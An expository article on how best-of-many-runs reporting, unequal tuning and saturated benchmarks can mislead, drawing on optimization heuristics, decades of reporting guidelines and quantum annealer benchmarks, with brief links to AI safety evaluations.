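# Benchmark saturation and best-of-many-runs reporting in AI safety evaluations

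## Best scores, repeated runs and score ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods or models. Designers of search algorithms have used benchmarks for decades, and developers of large language models now publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Companies and government institutes use safety benchmarks to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or how often its safeguards fail when a user asks for something harmful. These scores influence decisions about releasing a model.

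A table of benchmark scores can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Two methods may share the top score because the tasks are too easy to separate them, or because researchers ran each method many times and reported only the best result. One method may also come out ahead only because researchers spent weeks adjusting it and did not adjust its competitor. These problems are older than language models and are easiest to follow in optimization, where mathematicians can often prove what the best possible answer to a task is.

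### A small optimization task

The traveling salesman problem is a standard test of optimization methods: given a map of towns, find the shortest round trip that visits each town once. A map of 20 towns allows about 6 × 10^16 different round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost two years. Cleverer exact methods can still prove which trip is shortest. The length of that trip is the known optimum, the best possible answer to the task, which no method can beat. (On harder tasks the term also covers an answer that researchers generally accept as the best without having a proof.)

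Most methods for large maps search for a short route without proving that it is the shortest. A basic one starts from a random order of towns, reverses a stretch of the route whenever that makes the trip shorter, and stops when no reversal helps. The final trip is often somewhat longer than the optimum. A run is one execution of the method, with its own random choices. The seed is the number that fixes those choices, so anyone with the same program and seed can reproduce the run. A restart is a new run of the same method on the same map from a new random starting point, and a best-of-k result is the best result among k runs.

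Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a longer trip to escape a dead end, and a setting called temperature controls how often. The schedule sets how the temperature changes during a run and how long the run lasts. A slower schedule usually finds shorter trips but takes more time. Someone who tries twenty schedules before publishing has used a tuning budget of twenty settings. The baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with, may not have had twenty tries as well.

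A benchmark can consist of fifty such maps and a scoring rule. The score on each map is the optimal length divided by the length found, times 100, so a perfect answer earns 100. The ceiling is the highest score that any method could earn on the benchmark in practice, which can be below 100. For example, if a typing error makes the listed optimum on one map shorter than any real trip, no method can earn 100 on that map. A benchmark is saturated when the best methods all score near the ceiling and it no longer separates them.

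### A tie between unequal methods

Suppose that a method finds the known optimum in a share p of its runs. A single run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with repeated runs, even when each run has a small chance of succeeding. *A Quantum Adiabatic Evolution Algorithm Applied to Random Instances* gives the example of an algorithm that succeeds 4% of the time, for which 200 repetitions raise the chance of at least one success above 99.97%. Researchers who test language models call this probability pass@k when the runs are a model's k attempts at a task.

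Setting the expression equal to 0.99 and solving for k gives the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success:

k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

The calculated number of runs is rarely a whole number. *A Performance Estimator for Quantum Annealers* (2015) rounds it up, which makes sense for someone deciding how many runs to start. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) leaves it unrounded, because rounding produces sudden jumps that make it harder to measure how computing time grows with problem size.

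Now take a method A that finds the optimum in 5% of its runs and a method B that finds it in 50%.

| Runs | Chance that A finds the optimum at least once | Chance that B does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 78.5% | almost 100% |
| 90 | 99.0% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% |

With one run per map, the two methods would be easy to tell apart over a reasonable number of maps. But suppose each method gets 100 restarts on every map, and the paper reports only the best trip, without the number of restarts. A then reaches the optimum on a given map 99.4% of the time and B practically always. Over fifty maps of equal difficulty, A has roughly a 74% chance of a perfect score, in which case the reader sees the same result for both methods. Yet A needs 90 runs for a 99% chance of finding the optimum on one map, while B needs 7.

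If a run takes equally long with both methods, A needs about 13 times as much computation, but A would be the better choice if its runs were twenty times faster. Specialists in annealing machines therefore compare time to solution, which is the number of runs multiplied by the duration of one run. Readers of the table cannot make these comparisons without the number of restarts, the success rate and the running time.

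### A difference between identical methods

Restarts can also create a gap in reported scores between equally good methods. Suppose two methods are the same program under different names, tested on a harder benchmark where neither comes near the ceiling. Their scores vary from run to run around a mean of 70, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single run from the mean) of 2. If a paper reports the best of ten runs for the "new" method and a single run for the baseline, the new method's expected reported score is about 73.1, while the baseline's is 70.

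The figure comes from the theory of order statistics, which describes the largest, second largest and so on of a set of random draws. For n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, computes the expected largest value from the integral

n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of a single draw at x, Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all fall below x, and the factor n is there because any of the draws could be the largest. The integral is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With a standard deviation of 2, the expected best score is therefore 71.1 after two runs, 72.3 after five, 73.1 after ten and 75.0 after a hundred, even though the method stays the same. The best of ten runs will beat the single baseline run in ten cases out of eleven,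 because the highest of eleven equivalent draws is equally likely to be any one of them. An author who repeated this comparison on several benchmarks would therefore beat the baseline fairly consistently.

Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, and they cannot do so near a ceiling. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) estimates the expected best of n draws directly from an experiment's observed scores. The chance that all n draws fall at or below a score v is the share of observed scores at or below v, raised to the power n. Subtracting the same figure for scores strictly below v gives the chance that the best draw is exactly v. The expected best is the average of the observed scores weighted by these chances. For example, five runs that scored 67, 69, 70, 71 and 73 give an expected best of 70 for one draw (the mean), 71.1 for two and 72.3 for five. The estimate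 can never exceed the highest observed score, so it cannot be used to predict what a larger number of runs would have found.

### How far an average can be trusted

The usual alternative to the best score is the average, which is also uncertain. If single runs have standard deviation s, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n. This is the typical distance between the measured average and the true mean, which is the average over an endless series of runs. With a standard deviation of 2, ten runs give a standard error of 0.63 and a hundred runs give 0.2. The true mean lies within about two standard errors of the measured average in roughly 95% of experiments. If two methods in this example have ten runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.89, so a one-point gap would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring method is better.

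As the number of runs, k, increases, the average settles at 70 while the best score keeps rising, so a best score has no fixed meaning unless k is reported. Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, objects to tables of best results partly because the best solution comes from the tail of a distribution and is therefore harder to reproduce than the average. This holds in the example. If many laboratories each ran the program ten times, their best scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, nearly twice that of their averages.

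A success rate p measured over n runs also has a standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). If method A's 5% came from 100 runs, its standard error would be 2.2 percentage points. Raising or lowering the rate by one standard error changes the number of runs A needs from 90 to 62 or 161, so the figure of 90 is far less exact than it looks. Noori, Valiante and Rozada (2025), in *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers*, derive the minimum number of runs for a given accuracy and propose a procedure that adjusts the number during the experiment.

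In the extreme case, a method never succeeds during the test. *A Performance Estimator for Quantum Annealers* describes a task on which a quantum annealer, a special-purpose optimization machine, failed to find the optimum even once in 50 million readouts at its default setting. The formula for the number of runs has no answer when the measured p is zero, but the true p may be above zero. After n failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. For 50 million failures, this bound means that a 99% chance of success would take at least about 77 million readouts.

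A benchmark score usually averages over tasks as well as runs, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. A model that solves half of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points if those tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. Running the same 100 tasks again does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Johnson recommends testing all methods on the same tasks and comparing their results task by task, since the variation in difficulty then largely cancels out.

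No single statistic fully describes a method. *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (2023) points out that an algorithm could perform unacceptably in 49% of its evaluations without affecting the median. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends reporting several statistics, including the quartiles, minimum and maximum, along with the variation between seeds.

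### Ceilings, selection and tuning

A score ceiling hides differences between methods even when everyone reports honest averages. If two methods solve almost every map in every run, more runs will not show which is better at hard maps. That requires harder tasks or another measure, such as running time.

Reporting only the best run can hide a real difference between programs or create a false one. It hid the gap between A and B by raising both scores to the ceiling, and it created a gap between two copies of the same program because only one copy was run ten times. The remedy here is to report the number of runs and all their results, not to use harder tasks.

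Unequal tuning creates misleading differences between methods and is easy to confuse with selection among runs. Fresh runs distinguish the two, because the gain from a lucky seed disappears and the same program's expected score is still 70, while the gain from a good setting remains. The tuned method therefore does perform better than the untuned baseline, but this doesn't show that its underlying idea is better, because the baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning.

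In practice, a best score can reflect both luck and tuning. Suppose a program's true average score varies across settings with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, and each run adds random variation with the same standard deviation. An author who tries ten settings once each and reports the best score will report about 74.4 on average. A new run with the winning setting will average about 72.2. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from luck, and the rest came from tuning that could have been applied to the baseline too.

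### When the best result is the right one to report

Sometimes the aim is the solution itself. An engineer who finds a shorter route than any previously known can use it whether it took one run or a million. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, say that authors should report a best solution when it improves on the best published one or when none has been published. They add that such a result gives information about the task, not about the algorithm's performance.

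Researchers have disagreed about whether best results can also be used to compare algorithms. According to Ivković and colleagues, Eiben and Jelasity argued for the best result because it is what the user of a randomized algorithm wants. Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, rejected the main argument for preferring it to a central statistic such as the mean. Ivković and colleagues agree with Birattari and Dorigo that other researchers cannot reproduce a best result, but they find the mean uninformative for someone who plans to run the algorithm many times and keep the best answer.

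A user who can keep the best of several runs has good reason to care about the best score, which can rank methods differently from the mean. Suppose one method's scores have mean 70 and standard deviation 2, and another's have mean 69 and standard deviation 4. The first is better on average, but with ten runs each, the expected best scores are 73.1 and 75.2, so a user who can run a method ten times should choose the second. An attacker trying to get past a model's safeguards is often in the same position, since many failures may have few consequences and one success may be enough.

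Ivković and colleagues propose reporting quantiles, scores that a method reaches with a stated probability. If a method scores 1,000 or better in half of its runs, the formula for k runs gives a 93.75% chance that the best of four will be at least that good, and readers can repeat the calculation for however many runs they can do. Johnson proposes treating "perform k runs and take the best" as the algorithm under test, with k stated in its description and the time of all k runs included in its running time.

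## Optimization heuristics and the first reporting guidelines, 1978–2002

A heuristic is a method that searches for a good solution without proving that it is the best one. Examples include simulated annealing and the basic method of reversing stretches of a route. Mathematical analysis often fails to predict how well a heuristic will work, so researchers test it on a computer. From the late 1970s, several operations researchers and computer scientists tried to set rules for these tests. Their complaints included best-of-many reporting, unequal tuning and test sets that had become too easy.

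### A win on the standard instances

An instance is one case of a problem, such as a particular map for the traveling salesman problem. Researchers shared collections of instances, such as TSPLIB for the traveling salesman problem, and a paper on a new heuristic often reported results on one of these collections. Johnson calls such a paper a "horse race" paper because its purpose is to show that the new method beats earlier ones on standard instances.

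*Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods* (Barr, Golden and colleagues, 1995) says that a heuristic can be worth publishing because it is faster, more accurate or simpler than its competitors, works on a wider range of problems or depends less on its settings. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) describes a harsher practice, in which an investigator tests a new algorithm against known ones, submits a paper if the algorithm wins and writes it off as a failure if it loses.

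That practice selects results even when every author reports an honest average. Suppose ten groups each test a new method that is exactly as good as the baseline. About five will measure a small advantage by chance. If only those groups publish, readers will see five improvements and no failures.

### The first guidelines

Crowder, Dembo and Mulvey, three members of the Mathematical Programming Society's Committee on Algorithms, wrote the earliest standards. Their paper *Reporting computational experiments in mathematical programming* (1978) recommended how to present computational experiments, and *On Reporting Computational Experiments with Mathematical Software* (1979) summarized points for authors and referees. They noted that many journal papers already used computer results to rank competing programs, although no guidelines existed for running the experiments or presenting the results.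 They wanted researchers to design an experiment before running it and to make its results reproducible.

According to Lustig and Saltzman in *MPS Guidelines for Reporting Results of Computational Experiments*, the Society based its own guidelines on the 1979 article, and the journal *Operations Research* printed related ones in a 1981 editorial. They write that the Society revised its guidelines after various claims about Karmarkar's algorithm, a linear programming method that Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984.

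The revised version, *Guidelines for reporting results of computational experiments* (Jackson, Boggs, Nash and Powell, 1991), replaced step-by-step instructions with three principles: the results must be sufficient to justify the claims, the paper must give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and the referee has no duty to reproduce them. The first principle rules out some uses of best results. A table of the shortest routes a program found is enough to support the claim that it found them, but it does not show that the program is better than another one.

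### What Barr and colleagues asked authors to disclose

Barr and colleagues published their much more detailed guidelines in the first issue of the *Journal of Heuristics*. Many of the newer heuristics used random choices and had no natural stopping point, which gave authors more freedom in choosing what to report. The guidelines ask for the following information:

- The time needed to find the best solution should include all runs, also those that produced nothing worth reporting. Authors should test each instance with different seeds and document the random number streams.
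- For every instance, authors should give the parameter values or the rule that produced them, explain how they chose them, and show whether small changes affect the results.
- Authors should estimate how long the tuning took. Some heuristics take a week or two to write and another month or two to tune.
- Authors should document and justify the stopping rule. Barr and colleagues call it unethical to make long runs first and then devise a "self-serving rule".
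- Authors should report the time to the best solution as well as the total running time, and show how solution quality improves with time.
- Results should include a measure of variability and the types of instance on which the method fails.

Under the first of these rules, an author who ran a two-second program 100 times and printed the best route would have to report 200 seconds. For the relation between quality and time, Barr and colleagues suggest a graph or a ratio:

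r = (time to come within 5% of the best solution found) / (time to find that solution).

A method that needs ten minutes to find its best route, but comes within 5% of it after one minute, has a ratio of 0.1. A user who can accept a slightly longer route could stop much earlier.

The rule for tuned parameters is weaker. When the best solution comes from trying several settings, Barr and colleagues allow authors to report the average running time over those settings. If an author tried ten settings once each, this average would be only a tenth of the computation behind the result. (Authors may instead give the times for both standard and hand-tuned settings.)

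When a randomized heuristic has no other competitor, they also propose comparing it with a simple local search restarted repeatedly from random points. The new heuristic should do significantly better. This comparison can expose a method whose good results come mainly from many tries.

Barr and colleagues thought most researchers fell short of these standards. In their view, minimal or improvised testing was the norm, and other researchers had failed to replicate several published results. Because the solutions were unavailable, nobody could tell whether the reported values were right or contained typing errors. In 2001 Johnson still considered reproducibility perhaps the most violated of his principles. These are experienced researchers' impressions rather than counts of papers. Modern guidelines such as COSEAL's still ask authors to report the variation between seeds.

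### Hooker's objection to competitive testing

Hooker's article came next in the same issue. He objected to the competition itself, because it shows which algorithm is better but not why. Before a competition, authors put every clever device they can into their programs. Two programs therefore usually differ in many ways, and nobody can tell which device produced the win. Commercial programs make the problem worse because vendors keep some features secret. The most informative tests take place earlier, while an author is still choosing between designs, but authors tend to run those tests informally and leave them out of the paper.

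Hooker also doubts that anyone can make the competition fair. An author can tune a new program to the benchmark, but it is unclear how much tuning is legitimate or how much the author should then tune the competing program. Default settings do not solve this, since the author also picks the new program's defaults and has no reason to pick ones that do badly on current benchmarks.

Established programs may have decades of work behind them. Hooker cites Lustig, Marsten and Shanno on interior-point methods, which grew out of Karmarkar's algorithm. They suggested that researchers might have judged these methods too unpromising to pursue if the methods had arrived a couple of years later, after programs for the older simplex method had improved.

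The choice of benchmark instances also introduces bias. New instances usually enter the literature in a paper whose algorithm solves most of them, so benchmark collections fill up with instances that existing algorithms handle well. An algorithm with different strengths then does poorly on the collection, and its author is less likely to publish it. Hooker does not measure this effect, which could arise without any dishonesty.

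### Controlled experiments

Hooker's alternative is to change one feature of an algorithm, keep the rest constant and measure the effect. His main example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a set of logical formulas can each be made true or false so that all the formulas are true. One such set is "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". An algorithm can first try making x true, but the last two formulas then require y to be both true and false. Making x false leads to the same contradiction through the first two formulas, so no choice works.

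With many variables, the algorithm has to branch repeatedly, and the size of the search depends on which variable the branching rule selects next. Hooker and V. Vinay tested two explanations of why some rules work better than others. One was that good rules lead to subproblems likely to have a solution, and the other was that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible. They modeled both explanations mathematically and derived predictions about the rules. Experiments clearly refuted the predictions of the first explanation and were consistent with those of the second.

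The study used plain programs, some of them slower than those in the literature, so it contributed nothing by the usual standard of beating existing programs. Hooker regards it as a first step towards understanding why good rules work, which might later help someone design better ones.

He recommends a factorial design for studying the influence of the instances. The researcher lists factors that might affect performance, such as the size and density of a problem, picks several levels for each, and generates a set of instances for every combination. Three factors with three levels each give 27 combinations, so 20 instances per combination make 540 in total. The researcher can then measure the effect of one factor while holding the others fixed.

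The factors can include the algorithm's own settings. The experiment then shows performance over many settings, so nobody has to pick one for each competitor, which removes the dispute about fair tuning. Hooker also proposes counting search steps instead of seconds, so that the computer's speed and the programmer's skill no longer matter.

### The case for comparing finished methods

A company planning delivery routes needs to know which program to use, and an experiment with bare programs on deliberately artificial instances may not show this. Hooker partly accepts this point. He would keep benchmarks for finished products and assign competitive testing to development, not research. He also praises the DIMACS challenges, in which participants submitted programs for a common set of problems, for stimulating interest in responsible testing.

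Barr and colleagues see comparison as part of the research. They want authors to test a new heuristic against its best competitors, preferably in the same computing environment, and on all the standard problems it was designed for. A weak baseline could make almost any new method look useful.

Johnson also recommends comparing a new algorithm with well-studied competitors because it may be dominated, meaning that it is always slower than one of them and never finds better solutions. Few readers will care about a dominated algorithm, and its author can discover the problem only by making the comparison. Johnson also distrusts comparisons between programs that omit their usual speed-up techniques, because a technique may help one algorithm more than the other. Slow programs also limit the size and number of instances that a researcher can test.

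Yet a competition can lead researchers to reject a good method, as Johnson's example of simulated annealing shows. Several early papers claimed that other approaches dominated it, but their experiments used settings that severely limited its computing time. Later experiments with very long runs showed that it performed very well on the same kinds of problem, even against other long-running algorithms. The early experiments showed only that those particular implementations were poor. That finding would still have helped a user choosing between implementations, but it would have misled a researcher deciding whether to abandon simulated annealing.

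### Instances with known answers

Johnson's guide, drafted in 2001 and published in 2002, lists 35 "pet peeves" about experimental papers, including the "already-solved testbed". Researchers who want to compare a heuristic's solution with the optimum are tempted to use only instances whose optimum is already known. But people need heuristics mainly for instances whose optimum is too hard to find, and tests on solved instances leave these out. The nontrivial solved instances also tend to be small, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a method works on larger ones.

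Johnson says that most of these papers copy the optimum from the literature and do not seriously compare running times. This is his answer to a possible defense of the papers, that the heuristic is much faster than an exact method and the test measures how much quality the user gives up for speed.

He also objects to ranking heuristics mainly by how often they find the optimum. The Lin–Kernighan algorithm, a well-known heuristic, finds the optimum with high probability on most maps of 50 cities or fewer, so it and any comparable method would score near 100%. On large maps the probability falls towards zero for every method, so their scores again barely differ. The count also treats a route 0.1% longer than the optimum and one 20% longer as equal failures.

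Running times can also stop distinguishing between algorithms. Faster computers had made some old collections of test instances so easy that Johnson saw papers trying to establish which algorithm was fastest when no run took more than a second. He argues that if a tenfold difference matters for larger instances, the author should test those instances.

Researchers can get large instances with a known optimum by planting it, which means choosing a solution first and building the instance around it. Johnson warns that tests on such instances alone are likely to be unconvincing because the instances are narrow and artificial. For example, if 10,000 towns lie on a circle, the shortest round trip follows the circle. The basic method of reversing stretches of a route would earn a perfect score here, even though it often gets stuck on ordinary maps, because any other route crosses itself and a reversal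 that removes the crossing makes it shorter.

Barr and colleagues are more favorable to artificial instances, because a generator lets the researcher control their characteristics and sometimes supplies the optimum. They still want the instances to resemble real problems or test an important hypothesis. The disagreement matters for annealing machines, which researchers later tested on instances with planted solutions.

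For instances without a known optimum, Johnson recommends using a lower bound, which in the traveling salesman problem is a length that no route can be shorter than. The Held–Karp bound for this problem is usually close to the optimum, and by 2001 a public program could calculate it exactly for maps of up to a million cities. A route 3% longer than the bound is at most 3% longer than the optimum. But some problems have no good bound, and Barr and colleagues consider a gap of 20–30% too wide to be useful.

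### Single runs, best runs and running time

Johnson warns against inferring too much from one run on one instance, because a randomized algorithm can give widely varying results on the same instance. Authors who do more runs may be tempted to report the best result. That result is harder to reproduce than an average, and authors usually report it with the running time of a single run. If they don't also state the number of runs, readers can't work out the total running time needed to get it.

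Authors can also understate the time for a single run. Some stop the program as soon as it reaches the known optimum, although a user would not know the optimum and would have to let it continue. Others let the program finish but report only the time at which its best solution first appeared. If a ten-minute run finds its best solution after one minute, the running time is still ten minutes, because nobody could know at that point that the search would find nothing better. Johnson compares the shorter figure to the running time of a clairvoyant algorithm.

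Johnson also rejects the seemingly fairer rule of giving every method the same hour of computing time. On a machine ten times faster, all the methods would probably improve and their ranking could change. He would instead stop each program after a fixed number of search steps and report the solution quality and running time.

He is stricter about tuning than Barr and colleagues are. He lets authors use different settings for different instances only if they describe a well-defined procedure for choosing the settings and include the time that procedure takes in all reported running times.

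### Estimating the best of k runs

A user who plans to keep the best of k runs still needs to know how good that result is likely to be. The direct way to estimate this is to do k runs, record the best result, repeat this m times and average the recorded results. This takes mk runs but uses only m of their results. Johnson recommends the bootstrap, which draws new samples from results already collected. The researcher sorts all mk results and calculates the expected best of k random draws from them, with replacement, so the same result can be drawn more than once.

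Suppose six runs on one map give routes of 1,002, 1,010, 1,016, 1,024, 1,037 and 1,061 km. The shortest of k random draws from these routes, with replacement, is 1,002 km with probability 1 − (5/6)^k, and the chances for the other routes can be calculated similarly. Jesse Dodge and colleagues later used the same calculation for machine learning in *Show Your Work*, with the highest value as the best, and called it expected validation performance.

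| Best route among the draws | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 km | 16.7% | 42.1% | 59.8% |
| 1,010 km | 16.7% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| 1,016 km | 16.7% | 17.1% | 10.0% |
| 1,024 km | 16.7% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| 1,037 km | 16.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 1,061 km | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Expected best | 1,025.0 km | 1,010.0 km | 1,006.3 km |

The direct method would split the six runs into two groups of three and average the best result from each group. That average could range from 1,006 to 1,013 km, depending on how the runs were grouped. The bootstrap uses all six results and gives 1,010 km regardless of their order.

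Drawing with replacement slightly understates the benefit of repeated runs, because the same run may be drawn twice. The expected best of three different runs drawn from the six is 1,007.6 km, and of five different runs, 1,003.3 km. If the runs are independent, these estimates are correct on average, but estimating the best of k runs this way requires at least k runs. The difference between drawing with and without replacement shrinks as the number of runs grows.

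Six runs are too few for a reliable estimate. Without the run that found the 1,002 km route, the bootstrap estimate for k = 5 would be 1,012.7 km instead of 1,006.3 km.

Johnson adds that authors must measure preparation time separately, since a program may need to read the map and set up its data only once. If preparation takes 10 seconds and each run takes 2, the best of five runs takes 20 seconds, not the 60 that would result from counting preparation five times. One run would take 12 seconds and three runs 16, so the same six results also give three points on the curve of quality against time that Barr and colleagues wanted authors to report.

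## Annealing machines and untuned schedules, 2014–2026

Even an author who counts every run, as Johnson recommended, has to decide how long each run should last. This choice became important when researchers began testing whether machines built for optimization could beat ordinary computers, because a badly chosen run length could give them the wrong answer. Job and Lidar (2017) recount in *Test-driving 1000 qubits* that the University of Southern California installed its first quantum annealer from the company D-Wave in 2011.

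### Annealing and its schedule

D-Wave's machines solve Ising problems, named after a model of magnetism. An Ising problem has variables called spins, each either +1 or −1, and couplings between some pairs of spins. Each coupling lowers the total energy either when its two spins are equal or when they are opposite, depending on the coupling's sign. The task is to find the assignment of spins with the lowest total energy, called the ground state, which is the counterpart of the shortest route in the traveling salesman problem.

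Simulated annealing flips one spin at a time. It always accepts a flip that lowers the energy, and it accepts a flip that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. A flip that raises the energy by 1 has a 61% chance of being accepted at T = 2 but only a 0.7% chance at T = 0.2. As the schedule lowers the temperature, the program accepts fewer flips that raise the energy and settles into one assignment.

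Quantum annealing is a physical process in which each spin is a qubit. In D-Wave's machines, each qubit is a tiny superconducting loop. At the start, a field puts every qubit into an equal mixture of +1 and −1. The machine gradually weakens the field while strengthening the problem's couplings, then reads each qubit as +1 or −1. The schedule is the two curves for the field and the couplings, plus the length of the run.

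In theory, a slow enough transition ends in the ground state with high probability. In *Benchmarking a quantum annealing processor with the time-to-target metric*, King, Yarkoni and colleagues (2015) point out that this guarantee assumes perfect isolation from the surroundings. A real machine is not perfectly isolated, so they treat it as a heuristic and measure its performance by experiment.

### Time to solution

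Longer runs usually succeed more often, so the success rate p(t) depends on the run length t. The formula for the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of success, multiplied by t, gives the time to solution:

TTS(t) = t · ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p(t)).

The number of runs can't be less than one, since a user has to complete at least one run. Suppose a program has the following success rates on one task:

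| Run length | Success rate per run | Runs needed | Time to solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 458.2 | 4,582 |
| 100 | 30% | 12.9 | 1,291 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2.9 | 2,861 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 | 10,000 |

The best of these run lengths is 100, even though 70% of those runs fail. Shorter runs fail so often that the restarts take longer overall, and longer runs don't succeed often enough to make up for their extra time.

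Doubling the run length is worthwhile only if one long run succeeds more often than the better of two short ones. If a run of length t succeeds with probability p(t), two independent runs both fail with probability (1 − p(t))², so a run of length 2t must fail less often than that. For example, if the short run succeeds 10% of the time, the long one must succeed more than 19% of the time.

### A false speedup from a fixed run length

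Tests of quantum annealers often ask how quickly the computing time grows with the size of the task, because a method whose time grows more slowly will eventually win on large tasks. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, define the speedup for tasks of size N as

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N),

where C(N) is the time on a classical (ordinary) computer and Q(N) the time on the quantum machine. If the ratio rises with N, the quantum machine scales better. The result depends on which classical algorithm supplies C(N), and they warn that anyone can produce a speedup by choosing a poor one. They use the term "limited quantum speedup" for an advantage over a classical algorithm that takes the same approach, such as simulated annealing.

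To show how run length affects this ratio, they ran two programs on ordinary computers, simulated annealing and simulated quantum annealing, which imitates the quantum process. They measured the median time to solution over 1,000 random tasks, using several fixed run lengths. Long runs solved small tasks almost every time, so the total time grew slowly with task size at first. It grew much faster once the tasks became too hard for that run length and the program needed many restarts. Measuring the true growth requires finding the best run length for each task size.

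Rønnow and colleagues then plotted the time for simulated annealing divided by the time for simulated quantum annealing. In the first curve, both programs used their best run length at every size, and simulated quantum annealing became slower relative to simulated annealing as the tasks grew. In the second, they fixed the run length of simulated quantum annealing at 10,000 steps, and it appeared to become relatively faster. This was because the long runs wasted time on small tasks, and the waste shrank as the tasks grew.

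Using the same run length for every task size can make time to solution appear to grow much more slowly than it does. Suppose the best run length is 10 on small tasks and 1,000 on large ones, with a success rate of 50% in both cases. Each task then needs 6.64 runs for a 99% chance of success, so the time to solution rises from 66 to 6,644, a 100-fold increase. If the run length is instead 1,000 throughout, one run almost always solves a small task, so the time rises from 1,000 to 6,644 and appears to grow only 6.6-fold. A competitor whose time actually grows 50-fold would look much worse, although it scales better.

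Extra hardware can also look like a quantum speedup. The D-Wave Two used one qubit per spin, so larger tasks used more of the machine, and all its qubits worked at the same time. An ordinary processor updates the spins one after another. Rønnow and colleagues therefore compared the machine with a hypothetical classical annealer whose hardware also grew with the task, dividing the classical time by the number of spins, N. If the uncorrected ratio of classical time to D-Wave time rose fivefold between tasks with 100 and 500 spins, the corrected ratio would stay the same.

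Rønnow and colleagues applied these rules to a D-Wave Two running random Ising problems on up to 503 qubits. They found no evidence of a quantum speedup in the full data set, and comparisons on subsets of the tasks were inconclusive. They limit this finding to the kind of problem they tested.

### Planted solutions

A researcher can't calculate a success rate without knowing the ground state. Rønnow and colleagues found it with an exact algorithm, but such algorithms soon become too slow as problems grow. Hen, Job and colleagues avoided this step in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015) by constructing each problem around a known solution.

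They gave each spin a random value to form the planted solution and drew random closed loops along the connections between qubits. On each loop they chose couplings that the planted solution satisfied, then reversed one. In a loop of four spins that are all +1 in the planted solution, three couplings then favor equal neighbors and one favors opposite neighbors. Satisfying all four would require exactly one change of sign around the loop, but the number of changes must be even to return to the starting value. Every assignment therefore leaves at least one coupling unsatisfied, and the planted solution leaves exactly one.

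The full task is the sum of all the loops. No assignment can beat the planted solution on any loop, so none can beat it on the sum. The number of loops controls the difficulty. Tasks were hardest at about 0.17 loops per spin, and adding many more made them easier again, partly because overlapping loops can cancel each other's conflicts.

With this control, researchers can at least avoid easy planted instances, which partly answers Johnson's objection that such instances are narrow and artificial. King and colleagues still find it difficult to argue that such tasks are challenging enough or resemble real ones.

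Hen and colleagues also require the best run length for each problem size, and classical competitors whose hardware grows with the task. Their competitors included an algorithm that exploits the layout of D-Wave's chip. They distinguished between scoring simulated annealing by the best assignment found during a run and scoring it by the final one. The first score is never worse, but the second method is closer to how D-Wave's machine works.

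The D-Wave Two could not meet the requirement on run length because its runs lasted at least 20 microseconds, so Hen and colleagues had to operate it in what they call a suboptimal regime. When runs are too long, the measured time grows more slowly as problems get larger than it would with the best run length. The test can therefore rule out a speedup if the machine's time still grows faster than a competitor's, but slower growth doesn't prove one. Hen and colleagues found no evidence of a speedup on the hardest tasks and could not exclude one on some of the easier ones.

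Even a genuine lead over the best known classical method may not last. Job and Lidar mention a back-and-forth between quantum and classical methods on the problem Max E3LIN2, in which a new classical algorithm overtook the earlier methods.

### Time to target

A large task may have no known optimum unless it was built around a planted solution. King and colleagues, who worked for D-Wave, report that one specialized program found the presumed ground state of one type of task in about 0.1 seconds at the size of the company's 2011 machine, 15 seconds at the size of its 2013 machine, and 17 minutes at the size of its 2015 machine. The program did not prove that these states were optimal. A commercial solver needed hours or days to prove the optimum on the largest tasks.

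"Benchmarking a quantum annealing processor with the time-to-target metric" proposes measuring the expected time to find a solution at least as good as a chosen target. The researchers took 50,000 results from the D-Wave 2X for each task and ranked them by energy, with the lowest energy as the best. The strictest of their three targets was the 50th best result, the cutoff for the best 0.1%. They then measured how long software solvers needed to match it.

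A near-optimal target also reduces the effect of noise. An analog machine sets the couplings slightly wrong, so its best answer may be the optimum of a slightly different task. Counting only exact optima would treat that answer as a failure, even if it is very close to optimal for the original task.

If a run of length t reaches the target with probability p, the expected time to reach it is t/p. When successes are rare, the time needed for a 99% chance of reaching it is about 4.6 times as long. Figures from papers that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

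King and colleagues report that the D-Wave 2X was 2 to 15 times faster in total time than the best competing software on the largest tasks, except for one type of task. Counting only computation time, it was 8 to 600 times faster. The competing programs ran on a single processor thread, and King and colleagues do not claim a quantum speedup.

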